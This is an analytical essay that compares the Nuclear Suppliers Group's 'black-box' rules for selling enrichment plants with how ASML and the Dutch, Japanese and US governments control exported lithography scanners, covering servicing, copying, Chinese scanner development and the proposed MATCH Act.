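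The United States and Canada compromised by distinguishing old technologies from new ones. The draft of 20 November 2008 applied black-box terms to four existing processes, including centrifuges. McGoldrick describes it as leaving open the sale of new technologies without those terms. The draft text he reprints is stricter. It calls for terms for new technologies that are at least equivalent to the black-box ones, though governments could propose alternatives that would make cooperation easier. Canada had still lost the argument over centrifuges, the only technology it could realistically have bought and improved at the time.

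### The text of 2011

The draft then stalled for more than two years, because every change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent. Turkey objected to a clause that asked suppliers to weigh stability and security, fearing that they would regard its region as unstable. South Africa, the last to agree, objected to making the Additional Protocol compulsory. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity, and the NPT does not require it. Argentina and Brazil had not signed such a protocol and relied on their joint inspection agency instead. Meanwhile, the G8 countries said in July 2010 that they would follow the draft for at least a year.

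The members adopted a revised version at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011. The wording is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). The table compares it with the 2008 draft.

| Subject | Draft of November 2008 | Text of June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies under black-box terms | Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, lasers and electromagnetic separation | Any technology that had enriched uranium "on a significant scale" by 31 December 2008 |
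| New technologies | The NSG decides on terms before a test system starts | Partners may develop them together, and black-box terms apply before a prototype starts |
| Joint enterprises | No exception | Partners may share enabling technology |
| The buyer's reasons and the region's stability | Suppliers should consider both | Suppliers may consider "any relevant factors" |
| Additional Protocol | The buyer has one, or belongs to an equivalent regional arrangement | The supplier requires one or, "pending this", other appropriate safeguards |

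Most of the changes made the text easier to accept without forcing any supplier to sell. Hibbs argued that removing the clause on stability made no substantive difference, because suppliers can still refuse for any reason they consider relevant. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would sell enrichment technology to Argentina or Brazil, whatever the text allowed.

The new cut-off probably took laser enrichment off the list of established technologies, since no laser plant had operated on a large scale by 2008. Excluding it made technical as well as political sense. McGoldrick notes that the Australian laser process then being developed in the United States would be hard to black-box, because its lasers need a great deal of attention from the operator.

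### Who may buy a plant

Paragraph 6 sets out the tests that a recipient must pass before a supplier authorises the sale of an enrichment plant, its equipment or the technology for it. The recipient must:

- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it;
- not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement or under certain unresolved demands from the IAEA's board;
- follow the NSG guidelines and have reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
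- have an agreement with the supplier state that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer;
- accept agreed standards of physical protection and international safety standards.

The supplier should also require safeguards on all the recipient's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol or the temporary alternative. It should consult the other NSG governments about the terms before the transfer begins. It should encourage the recipient to accept supplier or multinational involvement instead of a purely national plant.

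A state that passes is "eligible", but no one has to sell to it. The first lines of paragraph 7 also require the special terms for enrichment to be consistent with Article IV and not take away the rights of eligible states. This let governments that believe in a right to enrich accept the text without giving up that position. Dissatisfied buyers can also cite these lines.

McGoldrick saw a risk in having a list of criteria, because a government that wanted to sell to a doubtful customer could point out that the customer met all of them. The old wording about restraint offered no such excuse.

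### What the supplier should withhold

Paragraph 7 contains the black-box rule. For an established technology, the supplier should withhold the enabling technology as far as practicable and seek the buyer's agreement to accept the equipment or plant on "conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The supplier may share what regulators need, and what the buyer needs for safe installation and operation, as long as this does not reveal the enabling technology.

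The guidelines don't require the supplier's own staff to install and repair the centrifuges, or say what should happen to broken ones. In this respect they are looser than the protocol Russia had signed with China in 2007, which at least provided for the disposal of failed machines. Paragraph 6 encourages supplier involvement, but that is all that remains of the American idea of a turnkey plant that the supplier helps to run. McGoldrick warned that a state could still take over a plant and reverse-engineer it, and that members might not all interpret black-boxing in the same way.

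Under the paragraph, the supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or operate the plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The promise also covers any other plant that uses the equipment or is "based on such technology", which would include a copy. The previous guideline allowed the recipient to go above 20 per cent if the supplier state consented, but the new text leaves out that exception.

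The supplier should also design the plant to prevent higher enrichment as far as practicable. For a centrifuge plant, this would presumably mean fixed cascades with too few stages to enrich much beyond the intended level. But operators can rearrange cascades, so the design would slow a determined state but not stop it. The ceiling is also high, since a plant that reaches it has already done most of the work towards bomb material. Under paragraph 7, the two states should therefore also consult the IAEA before construction starts, so that they can make the plant easier to inspect.

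The exception for joint enterprises is broad. Partners may hold and share enabling technology if they agree through their established procedures. A joint enterprise is a development or production effort between several countries, or between companies of which at least two are incorporated in different countries. This definition fits Urenco and ETC, whose partners already shared centrifuge technology, and it addresses the Spanish and Swiss worry about joining Urenco later. In principle, a supplier could also use the exception to give a customer the designs by forming a new joint company with it. The customer would presumably still have to pass the tests in paragraph 6. In Urenco's case, the three governments would also have to agree unanimously, so how strict the exception is depends on the partners who apply it.

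### Copies, resale and the return of equipment

Two older paragraphs give the supplier state rights that last beyond the sale. Under paragraph 9, a buyer needs the supplier's consent to pass on an enrichment plant, its equipment or the related technology, and also to transfer plants or equipment of the same type "derived from" what it received. A country that bought a centrifuge plant and copied the machines would therefore need the original supplier's consent to sell the copies abroad. The supplier state must secure these rights through assurances between governments before the original sale.

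Retransfer consent of this kind is more durable than withheld know-how, because the requirement still applies after others acquire it. But proving that a machine is a derivative would be as hard for a future supplier as it is for Russia with the Chinese centrifuges.

Under Paragraph 4, the buyer must promise before a sale that, if the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, the buyer and the supplier will work out other means of verification. If the buyer then rejects these, it should let the supplier take back the "transferred and derived" items on request. The NSG adopted the fallback verification provision in 2005, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

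The Treaty of Washington gives the European suppliers no such right at Eunice. Even where suppliers have that right, a state that has shut out inspectors is unlikely to let foreign engineers dismantle tens of thousands of centrifuges and ship them home. A promise to return the centrifuges would be more useful as a legal basis for sanctions, or for ending other nuclear trade, than as a way to recover them.

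None of these rules is binding on the suppliers. Each government applies them through its own export law, and the NSG neither approves individual sales nor has a procedure for settling disputes. When Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station in 2001, it relied on the guidelines' exception for safety. Most members thought it had broken its commitment, but they could only object. The terms become legally enforceable between governments when a supplier and a buyer write them into their own agreement.

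### Sales and reviews since 2011

No supplier is known to have sold an enrichment plant to a newcomer under paragraph 7. Viski found no open sale of this kind from the group's founding to 2012, and de Klerk expected the new text to have little immediate effect. The NSG's 2026 history mentions none either, but it is weak evidence for the later years because it does not list members' exports. Deliveries to the plant at Eunice since 2011 do not count, because the paragraph does not apply to sales to the United States.

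Russia came close to selling a plant to a newcomer. According to McGoldrick, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, agreed in a secret 1995 protocol to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant. After American pressure, Russia promised to limit its nuclear cooperation with Iran to the Bushehr reactor project while construction lasted. The guidelines of the time already called for restraint, but they did not stop a member from making the offer.

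Paragraph 7 calls for a review of the enrichment terms every five years from 2013. Any discussions that took place have not changed the substance of the terms. The text in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) matches that of 2011 except for numbering and small changes in wording, and so does the Nuclear Suppliers Group's text of July 2023. The group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023) describes the 2023 changes as technical updates to its lists of controlled goods. The group later announced on its website a July 2025 update to the list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, but no newer version of the main guidelines.

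It isn't clear whether the members held all the scheduled reviews. The NSG's 2026 history does not mention them, but it also leaves out the 2011 agreement. The compromise may be hard to reopen because any of the 48 members can block a change.

### Why the American and Chinese plants are limited precedents

Paragraph 1 restricts the main guidelines to transfers to states without nuclear weapons. Only the controls on retransfer apply to transfers to any state. The United States, China and France all have nuclear weapons, and all had enriched uranium for decades before they received foreign centrifuges. France equipped its new plant with ETC machines. Every recent enrichment transfer by an NSG member that McGoldrick lists went to one of these three countries.

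The suppliers therefore had less to lose than they would in selling to a country without nuclear weapons. If American or Chinese engineers learned to copy a centrifuge, the supplier would face a new competitor, but no additional country would be able to make a bomb. This may help explain why Russia accepted such loose terms at first. A supplier selling to a country without nuclear weapons would have reason to be stricter, and other governments would press it to be.

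The Chinese record is also a poor guide to how quickly a newcomer could copy a plant. A country without China's research experience and industry would probably need much longer. But a newcomer that wanted a bomb might try harder than China did in the 1990s, when the imported plants met its civilian needs.

American restraint over tritium is also hard to generalise from, because a newcomer that exports no nuclear technology would not have to worry about customers following its example.

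Inspection is the one part of black-box supply that should work better with a newcomer. The United States and China can choose which civilian plants to offer to the IAEA, but a buyer that met the tests in paragraph 6 would have all its nuclear material under safeguards, so it would have to declare a copied plant and let inspectors in. If it hid the copy, it would breach its safeguards agreement as well as its contract, and suppliers could respond by cutting off its nuclear trade.

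## What a scanner buyer receives and what the maker keeps

Lithography has no counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's black-box rule. ASML protects its technology mainly for commercial reasons, but the result resembles black-box supply. However, a chipmaker's engineers see much more of a scanner than an operator sees of a centrifuge, and the scanner requires support from its maker for as long as it runs.

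According to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025, ASML sold 327 scanners that year, 48 EUV and 279 DUV. It also earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales, from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had.

### From the suppliers' modules to the buyer's plant

An EUV scanner contains about 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and two kilometres of hosing, according to VerWey. ASML designs the machine as a whole and combines modules from specialist firms. Zeiss supplies the mirrors, the German company Trumpf supplies the laser that vaporises the tin, and the Dutch firm VDL supplies the vessel in which this happens. About 80 per cent of ASML's bill of materials comes from suppliers, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report.

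ASML knows how the modules work together, but it could not replace Zeiss. The two companies have an exclusive arrangement, and ASML writes that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long time. Copying the scanner therefore requires knowledge that ASML does not have.

The buyer learns little at this stage about how the parts are made, but it can learn to use a new model before it owns one. ASML and the Belgian research institute Imec share a laboratory in Veldhoven, ASML's home town, with a scanner of the newest EUV type. ASML calls it High-NA because its optics gather light over a wider angle. According to Bits&Chips' *Samsung takes delivery of first high-NA EUV system*, all of ASML's EUV customers gained access to that machine so they could start developing their production processes on it.

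A standard EUV scanner ships in pieces, in 40 containers that take 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Intel received the first modules of the first High-NA scanner in December 2023, according to Middleton (2024), *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*. The whole machine weighed about 150 tonnes and needed 250 crates, and 250 engineers from ASML and Intel worked on assembling it in Oregon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*.

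A centrifuge's casing hides the rotor from the people who run the plant, whereas Intel's engineers helped to assemble the scanner. They could see how the modules connect, how much room each one takes and in what order they go in. They presumably had no reason to open the modules that hold the mirrors, and even a close look at a mirror would not have taught them how Zeiss polishes it.

### Acceptance tests and the first wafers

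The buyer then checks that the scanner does what the contract promises. Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* describes these tests for the production version of the High-NA machine. Under conditions like those of normal production, the scanner must expose 175 wafers an hour and align each layer with the one below to within 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms.

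ASML normally does much of its scanner testing in its own factories. In recent years it has sped up some deliveries by moving part of the final testing, and the formal acceptance, to the buyer's site. The buyer then sees checks that ASML would otherwise have done at the factory.

A buyer learns from acceptance tests exactly how well the scanner performs, and therefore what a copy would have to achieve, but not how ASML achieved that performance. Similarly, someone who measures a centrifuge rotor does not learn how its maker formed it.

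In its annual report, ASML specifies a throughput of 220 wafers an hour for its standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, although its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives 230 in the same report. Each wafer has to pass through the scanner once for every layer that needs EUV. At 220 an hour, a scanner that never stopped would make 5,280 passes a day, enough to complete the EUV layers on 264 wafers if the chip design had 20 such layers.

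Even after accepting a machine, a chipmaker typically needs 12 to 18 months to prepare for high-volume production, according to Fouquet. Much of what it learns in that time stays with the chipmaker.

### What the chipmaker keeps from ASML

The formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print, which engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, helps to show who knows what:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. ASML and Zeiss build both into the machine. For EUV, λ is 13.5 nanometres, and NA is 0.33 in the standard scanner and 0.55 in the High-NA one. The remaining factor, k₁, covers everything else that affects how finely the pattern prints, such as the mask design, the way the scanner shapes its light, and the light-sensitive coating on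 the wafer.

With a k₁ of 0.4, the standard scanner prints features of about 16 nanometres. A chipmaker that lowers k₁ to 0.35 can print features of about 14 nanometres on the same machine. Two companies with identical scanners can therefore print features of different sizes, and each wants to keep its methods secret from the other.

The chipmaker also keeps private its customers' chip designs, its recipes for the other production steps and its yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer can take up to six months and hundreds of steps to become finished chips. The scanner performs only some of those steps, so ASML could not calculate the yield even if it had all of the scanner's records.

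The chipmaker's secrecy is only partial. ASML sells inspection machines that measure the printed patterns, and software that predicts how a mask will print. Its specialists also work with customers to collect information for improving the scanners' performance. Because ASML supplies competing chipmakers (its two largest customers accounted for 38 per cent of sales in 2025), its customers have good reason to limit what it sees and how it may use that information.

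The governments behind the Treaty of Washington handled the same difficulty in its annex on secret American data. ASML and the chipmakers have confidentiality agreements instead. In practice, ASML can probably find out how heavily a scanner is used without learning whether it is helping to make phone processors or AI chips.

### Repair for as long as the scanner runs

A scanner that stops can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*. The company therefore employs about 10,000 people in customer support and keeps spare parts near its customers' plants. It delivers more than 99 per cent of requested parts within 24 hours.

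EUV machines need this help more than other scanners do. A light source running nonstop hits more than four billion droplets of tin a day, and some of the tin ends up on the nearest mirror. The optics work in a vacuum, so reaching a part can be a major job. The scanner also depends on ASML's software, which uses measurements from printed wafers to correct later exposures. ASML writes that its machines could not make the smallest features without this software.

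Diagnosing a failed scanner takes data as well as tools. ASML (2026) says that its machines generate terabytes of data, and that engineers search error logs and past service records for the cause of a fault. In early trials with the French company Mistral AI, AI tools found certain errors more than 70 per cent faster than before, and as accurately as engineers did. A chipmaker has records only from its own scanners, whereas ASML can compare machines across the world and gains hard-to-copy experience with every repair.

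ASML also improves scanners after selling them. The NXE:3800E is specified to expose 220 wafers an hour, 37 per cent more than the previous model, the NXE:3600D. ASML has been upgrading machines already in customers' plants to that specification, so an owner who fell out with ASML would lose future upgrades as well as repairs.

The company teaches customers' engineers to do part of the repair work. They learn to find faults and maintain the machines at its training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and a customer website provides manuals and software tools. In the terms of the nuclear guidelines, this is technology for "use". It does not teach anyone to produce a scanner, but it means more people understand how the machine works inside.

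Used parts could also reveal the technology. Russia did not get rules on what China did with broken centrifuges until 2007. ASML has a commercial reason to take parts back because it can repair and reuse them. In 2025 it reused 90 per cent of the parts that came back from customers and its own factories. That figure does not measure how many worn parts customers keep, which someone could study.

Suppliers therefore have much more control over the repair of EUV scanners than of centrifuges. A centrifuge plant can keep running with failed machines left in place. If ASML stopped supporting an EUV scanner, the owner's trained staff could keep it running for some time, but they would eventually need a part that only ASML or one of its suppliers makes. This gives supplier states a reason to control servicing as well as sales.

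### Why older DUV machines are easier to keep running

ASML has less control over DUV scanners, and the least over the oldest ones. DUV scanners have no tin source and no vacuum around the optics. Many have been in use for decades, so plenty of engineers outside ASML know them, and owners can take parts from retired machines. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies to do it. The warning covers all its products, but this is most likely to happen with older DUV machines.

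About 95 per cent of the scanners that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, and many have changed hands. More people therefore have a chance to open them. ASML refurbishes and resells some of them itself, and ASML (2026) reported sales of 27 used systems in 2025 and 38 in 2024.

ASML has lost some of the knowledge needed to make the PAS 5500, a scanner it introduced in the early 1990s. Nearly all of these scanners still work, and ASML wants to support them until at least 2035. But their electronics have become obsolete, suppliers have stopped supporting some parts, and engineers who knew the machine have retired, so ASML has had to recover documents and reverse-engineer components of its own product. If this is difficult for ASML, it would be harder for an outsider. ASML's experience also suggests that a capable company can work out individual parts of an old scanner without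 the full drawings.

### The reported remote shutdown

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The machines belong to TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* repeats this account but includes no confirmation from ASML.

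According to its own publications, ASML collects data from its machines to diagnose faults and sells software that monitors their performance. Its company history adds that support engineers have used augmented reality to help customers from overseas. These publications don't establish that ASML can send a command that stops a scanner, or how long the scanner would stay off. The published terms for centrifuges in China and New Mexico contain nothing similar.

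### A few hundred machines

ASML says it shipped its 100th EUV scanner in 2020, and it sold a total of 92 in 2024 and 2025. If it sold them at about the same rate from 2021 to 2023, it had delivered around 330 by the end of 2025. By comparison, Russia's first three plants in China alone needed about 400,000 centrifuges.

Because there are so few machines, ASML can know where each one is and regularly send its own staff to it. An EUV scanner is far too large and expensive to remove unnoticed, whereas a plant manager could take a failed centrifuge from a hall of 100,000 without anyone outside noticing. Taking a scanner apart for study would stop production on it, and ASML would soon notice that the owner had stopped ordering parts. Moving a scanner is also a large job, and ASML offers customers a relocation service with its own procedures and tools.

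The small number of scanners also makes each one more valuable to someone trying to copy it. An engineer studying centrifuges can destroy ten and still have plenty left, but an engineer with a single scanner would have no replacement after ruining it.

DUV scanners fall between the two. ASML sold 653 of them in 2024 and 2025, and thousands of its machines are in use worldwide. Chinese customers made up 29 per cent of the company's sales in 2025. Because the Dutch government bars Chinese firms from buying EUV scanners, the scanners they bought were DUV.

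If China struggles to build an EUV scanner, that is mainly because it has been refused one, so its engineers have had no delivered machine to study. Only the DUV scanners China has bought show how well a capable country can copy a machine it receives without the knowledge behind it.

### Thefts and former employees

ASML says in its annual report that outsiders and its own employees have stolen intellectual property from it, and that its suppliers face similar risks. It also says that, to its knowledge, no security incident in 2025 had a material impact.

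In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, had taken trade secrets about mask-preparation software. In early 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. Like the Khan affair, both cases involved people who had worked for the supplier, rather than a customer who had opened a machine.

Insiders are a larger problem for ASML than they were for the centrifuge makers because ASML has so many. It employs more than 44,000 people, of whom about 4 per cent, or roughly 1,800, left in 2025. In January 2026 it announced changes that could cut another 1,700 positions. Most of these people know only a small part of the machine and have a duty of confidentiality to the company. But a rival that hires enough of them from the right departments can put together a good deal of knowledge that it could not get by examining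 a scanner.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to its sources, the team used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. If the account is right, China used both weak points in ASML's protection: former employees and older machines that the company no longer controls.

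### Chinese DUV scanners in 2026

China has begun to produce its own immersion scanners, which print through a thin layer of water and are the most advanced kind of DUV machine. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. According to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), two people familiar with the programme told The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai, which they did not name, was making the machines. The first were due in 2026 at the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

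Immersion scanners are the most advanced scanners that Chinese chipmakers can buy under export controls. They print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure. A chipmaker can reach the 7-nanometre class by splitting a layer's pattern over several exposures, but each extra exposure takes more scanner time and adds another chance for the layers to be misaligned.

ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day on the news. ChinaTechNews contrasts the news with a forecast made a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that China would not produce such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. But China has not yet reached commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. The ASML figure presumably covers only immersion scanners, since the company sold 279 DUV machines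 of all kinds in 2025.

Five machines a year would not replace what China buys from ASML, but their makers could learn a lot from them. A scanner in a working factory runs day and night, and the designers can see from its failures what to fix. CNNC took eight years to get from the first centrifuge of its new programme to a working plant. The scanner makers may be at a similar stage, with a machine that works but without the experience of making and supporting hundreds.

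It is unclear how much the Chinese scanner draws on ASML's machines. Chinese chipmakers have run and maintained ASML immersion scanners for years, so engineers had ample chance to study them, but that does not prove that anyone copied one. As with the Chinese centrifuges, an outsider would need design details that neither side has published to tell. The DUV record suggests that supplying machines without the technology to make them has delayed domestic production for a long time. ASML had dominated immersion lithography for about two decades when the Chinese machines appeared. Some of that delay came from weak demand, because Chinese chipmakers had little reason to prefer an untried domestic scanner while they could buy ASML's freely.

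### The harder problem of EUV

Chinese companies and officials have also been publicising progress on EUV, but Jo (2026) judges in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that they are still far behind ASML. According to James, China's EUV machine was a prototype that had made no chips as of August 2026.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype light source for an EUV scanner. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the company claimed that 90 per cent of it was of local origin. The source produces 15 watts, while ASML demonstrated one of 1,000 watts in April 2025. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Li also names long-term stability as a major problem, and a chipmaker needs a source that runs for weeks. The prototype is three to five years from mass production, which would mean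 2029 to 2031.

Besides a light source, a Chinese maker would need mirrors to match Zeiss's, stages that position wafers to within a nanometre, and software that keeps everything aligned. But it does not have to start from nothing. VerWey notes that much of EUV was developed in public, through papers, conferences and patents over some 30 years. Black-box terms cannot protect what researchers have already published, and a latecomer also knows which approach succeeded, which ASML did not know when it began.

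The published science leaves out much of the work of making a reliable product. ASML had Zeiss's optics and the support of the world's leading chipmakers when it shipped its first supposedly production-ready EUV scanners in 2013. But the first electronic devices with chips made using EUV scanners did not go on sale until 2019.

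## Government control over exported scanners, 2019–2026

The Netherlands controls scanners mainly by granting or refusing ASML export licences, which bind the exporter and not the buyer. A Chinese chipmaker that already owns a scanner needs no Dutch permission to run it, but ASML may need permission to repair it or send a spare part. Japan's controls work in much the same way, while the United States also claims authority over machines made in other countries. The table lists the main measures as of 5 December 2026.

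| Measure | Legal instrument | Effect before export | Effect after export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of EUV sales to China, since 2019 | Licence under the EU Dual-Use Regulation | ASML cannot ship | None needed, as no machine is delivered |
| Dutch DUV rules of 2023, widened in 2024 | National regulation alongside the EU one | ASML needs a licence | ASML needs a licence for services and specific spare parts |
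| Japanese rules of 2023 | Rules under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | The maker needs a licence | Only where a part or document itself needs a licence |
| US rules since 2022 | Commerce Department rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licences, including for some foreign-made machines | Controls on resale abroad, parts, software and work by Americans |
| MATCH Act, still a bill | US statute, if Congress passes it | Would end immersion DUV sales to China | Would restrict servicing |

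### The EUV licence that ran out

The Dutch government blocks sales of EUV scanners to China by withholding export licences, although no Dutch law forbids the sales. The EU Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civil and military uses, requires a licence to export the scanners. ASML once had one, but it expired and the government did not renew it, according to Wccftech's *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*, which cites Reuters. SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced chips, had bought one EUV scanner. It never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026).

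The refusal is a Dutch decision. Tom's Hardware attributes it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agrees on common lists of sensitive goods, but the arrangement is no more binding than the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A later Dutch government could reverse the refusal without changing any law. While it lasts, it works better than any condition of sale, because China has no delivered machine to study or misuse.

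### The DUV rules of 2023 and 2024

In January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed in Washington to restrict sales of more advanced DUV scanners to China. They never published the agreement, and each government then wrote its own rules. Fedasiuk and Torres describe the result in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours tighter controls.

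The Dutch regulation took effect in September 2023 and required a licence for ASML's newer immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards. A year later the government added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The delay mattered because Chinese companies were buying many of the older machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies acquired close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, most of them from the 1980 series.

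In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government stressed that the 2024 measure neither bans exports nor singles out any country. Officials judge each application by the nature of the goods, the declared end use and the end user. In other answers that year, the government said the wider licence requirement also covers services for the less advanced machines, including specific spare parts. The Dutch government can therefore restrict the use of a scanner years after delivery by refusing to let ASML service it.

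In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for a range of chipmaking equipment, including immersion scanners like Nikon's. As in the Netherlands, the government decides on each shipment before it leaves but has no direct control over a machine already exported. Neither country had adopted the blanket refusal of licences for China that many in the US Congress wanted. The Dutch curbs on immersion scanners were still only partial in April 2026, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026).

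### How the United States claims authority over Dutch machines

Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States can regulate an item made abroad if it is a direct product of American technology or software. The rules can apply to ASML's scanners because important subsystems come from the United States, including light sources from Cymer in California. If the Commerce Department extended the rules to all immersion scanners bound for China, ASML would need an American licence to ship one from the Netherlands, even if the Dutch government had approved the sale. If ASML shipped without a licence, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize assets, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

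The United States has already used its authority over Dutch machines. From late 2023 it required licences for some NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners going to advanced Chinese factories, until the Dutch government took over licensing both models in September 2024. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also restricted software that could adapt DUV scanners for multi-patterning, which splits one layer's pattern over several exposures. Its October 2022 rules had already restricted servicing by barring American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence.

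American law also applies to controlled goods after delivery, and an owner may need a US licence to send them from one foreign country to another. In practice this resembles the retransfer consent that nuclear suppliers ask for. But a nuclear supplier's right comes from a promise by the recipient's government, while the United States asserts its right under its own law, against companies in countries that may never have agreed to it. No published treaty gives the United States a veto over ASML's exports like the vetoes the Almelo partners gave one another over centrifuge exports.

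These powers have depended on who is president. The Commerce Department can tighten or loosen its rules without approval from Congress (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*).

### Whether DUV sales defeat the EUV ban

Refusing to sell China EUV scanners is meant to keep it from making advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that DUV sales undermine this aim, because multi-patterning lets Chinese firms make fairly advanced chips on immersion DUV scanners. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners. It is now working on a 5-nanometre process. Fedasiuk and Torres expect this to cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with as few as a fifth of the chips working. A commercial firm would probably abandon such a process, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to bear the cost.

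Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the scanners China bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. One machine exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, so it could make 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped, and 90 machines could make 216 million. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine. Each wafer therefore needs roughly 90 to 115 exposures, so the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year if immersion scanners did all the steps. Actual output would be lower because no factory runs its machines without a break. Reaching several million would require simpler scanners to handle the coarser layers.

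Even a small part of that capacity would be enough for Huawei's plans. Its target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the processor chips that go into its AI accelerators. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 12 work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, or some 15 million exposures. Thirteen scanners could do that while standing idle half the time. China has several hundred immersion scanners, and although most of them print other chips, the number of scanners clearly does not limit Huawei's output at this scale. Yield, memory, packaging or other equipment is more likely to limit it.

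This supports the claim that DUV sales have opened a way around the EUV ban. It also suggests that ending new sales now would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next year or two, but would matter more if China tried to approach TSMC's volumes. By Fedasiuk and Torres's own figures, China produces only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the American-led chip industry. The EUV ban has therefore held China back considerably despite the DUV sales.

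ASML (2025) answered the criticism in a written reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, saying that it sells Chinese chipmakers old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. That is true of the very best chips, but the critics worry about chips one or two generations behind. ASML added that a chipmaker also needs machines from other suppliers, including American ones. A member of the Dutch parliament had made this point more sharply in 2024, asking why Washington pressed the Dutch over scanners while letting American firms sell China the etching machines that advanced chips also require. This is a fair complaint about burden-sharing, but it doesn't show that the scanners are harmless.

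ASML's better argument is that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this in October 2026, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The enrichment record gives this some support, since China showed little urgency about its own centrifuges while Russian plants met its needs. But China is already making immersion scanners while it can still buy ASML's, so continued sales have not prevented a domestic industry.

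The Dutch government defends its method of control more than any particular sale. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma calls the approach "surgical", aimed at specific security risks and unwanted end uses. Fedasiuk and Torres object that declared end use is a poor guide because the same scanner can print 28-nanometre chips for cars and 7-nanometre chips for AI. They would control scanners by capability, with a presumption of refusal for all of China. This would be simpler to enforce, but it would stop sales to factories that make only ordinary chips.

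### The MATCH Act and machines already sold

If China already has enough scanners for Huawei's needs, servicing matters more than new sales. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site in China. They want the Dutch government to stop this maintenance for machines that can produce near-frontier chips.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would pressure it to do so. The House text of March 2026 (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) directs American officials to seek countrywide controls from allies. It also calls for allies to require licences for exports to listed factories and for servicing equipment there, with a "policy of denial". Allies would have 150 days to align their rules. After that, the Commerce Department would itself apply American controls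 to their companies' equipment.

The Netherlands already requires licences for some of this servicing, so the dispute there is over whether to grant them. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked Sjoerdsma whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. He answered in May that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and exceptions, but did not say whether ASML would have to break contracts. He was much firmer that the government opposes, on principle, applying American law to Dutch companies. In November his ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

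In his June answers to parliament, the minister describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial (Sjoerdsma, 2026). China has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out such laws. ASML could therefore risk American penalties if it kept servicing scanners in China, and Chinese penalties if it stopped. Urenco does not face this problem in New Mexico, because the United States agreed to the restrictions by treaty.

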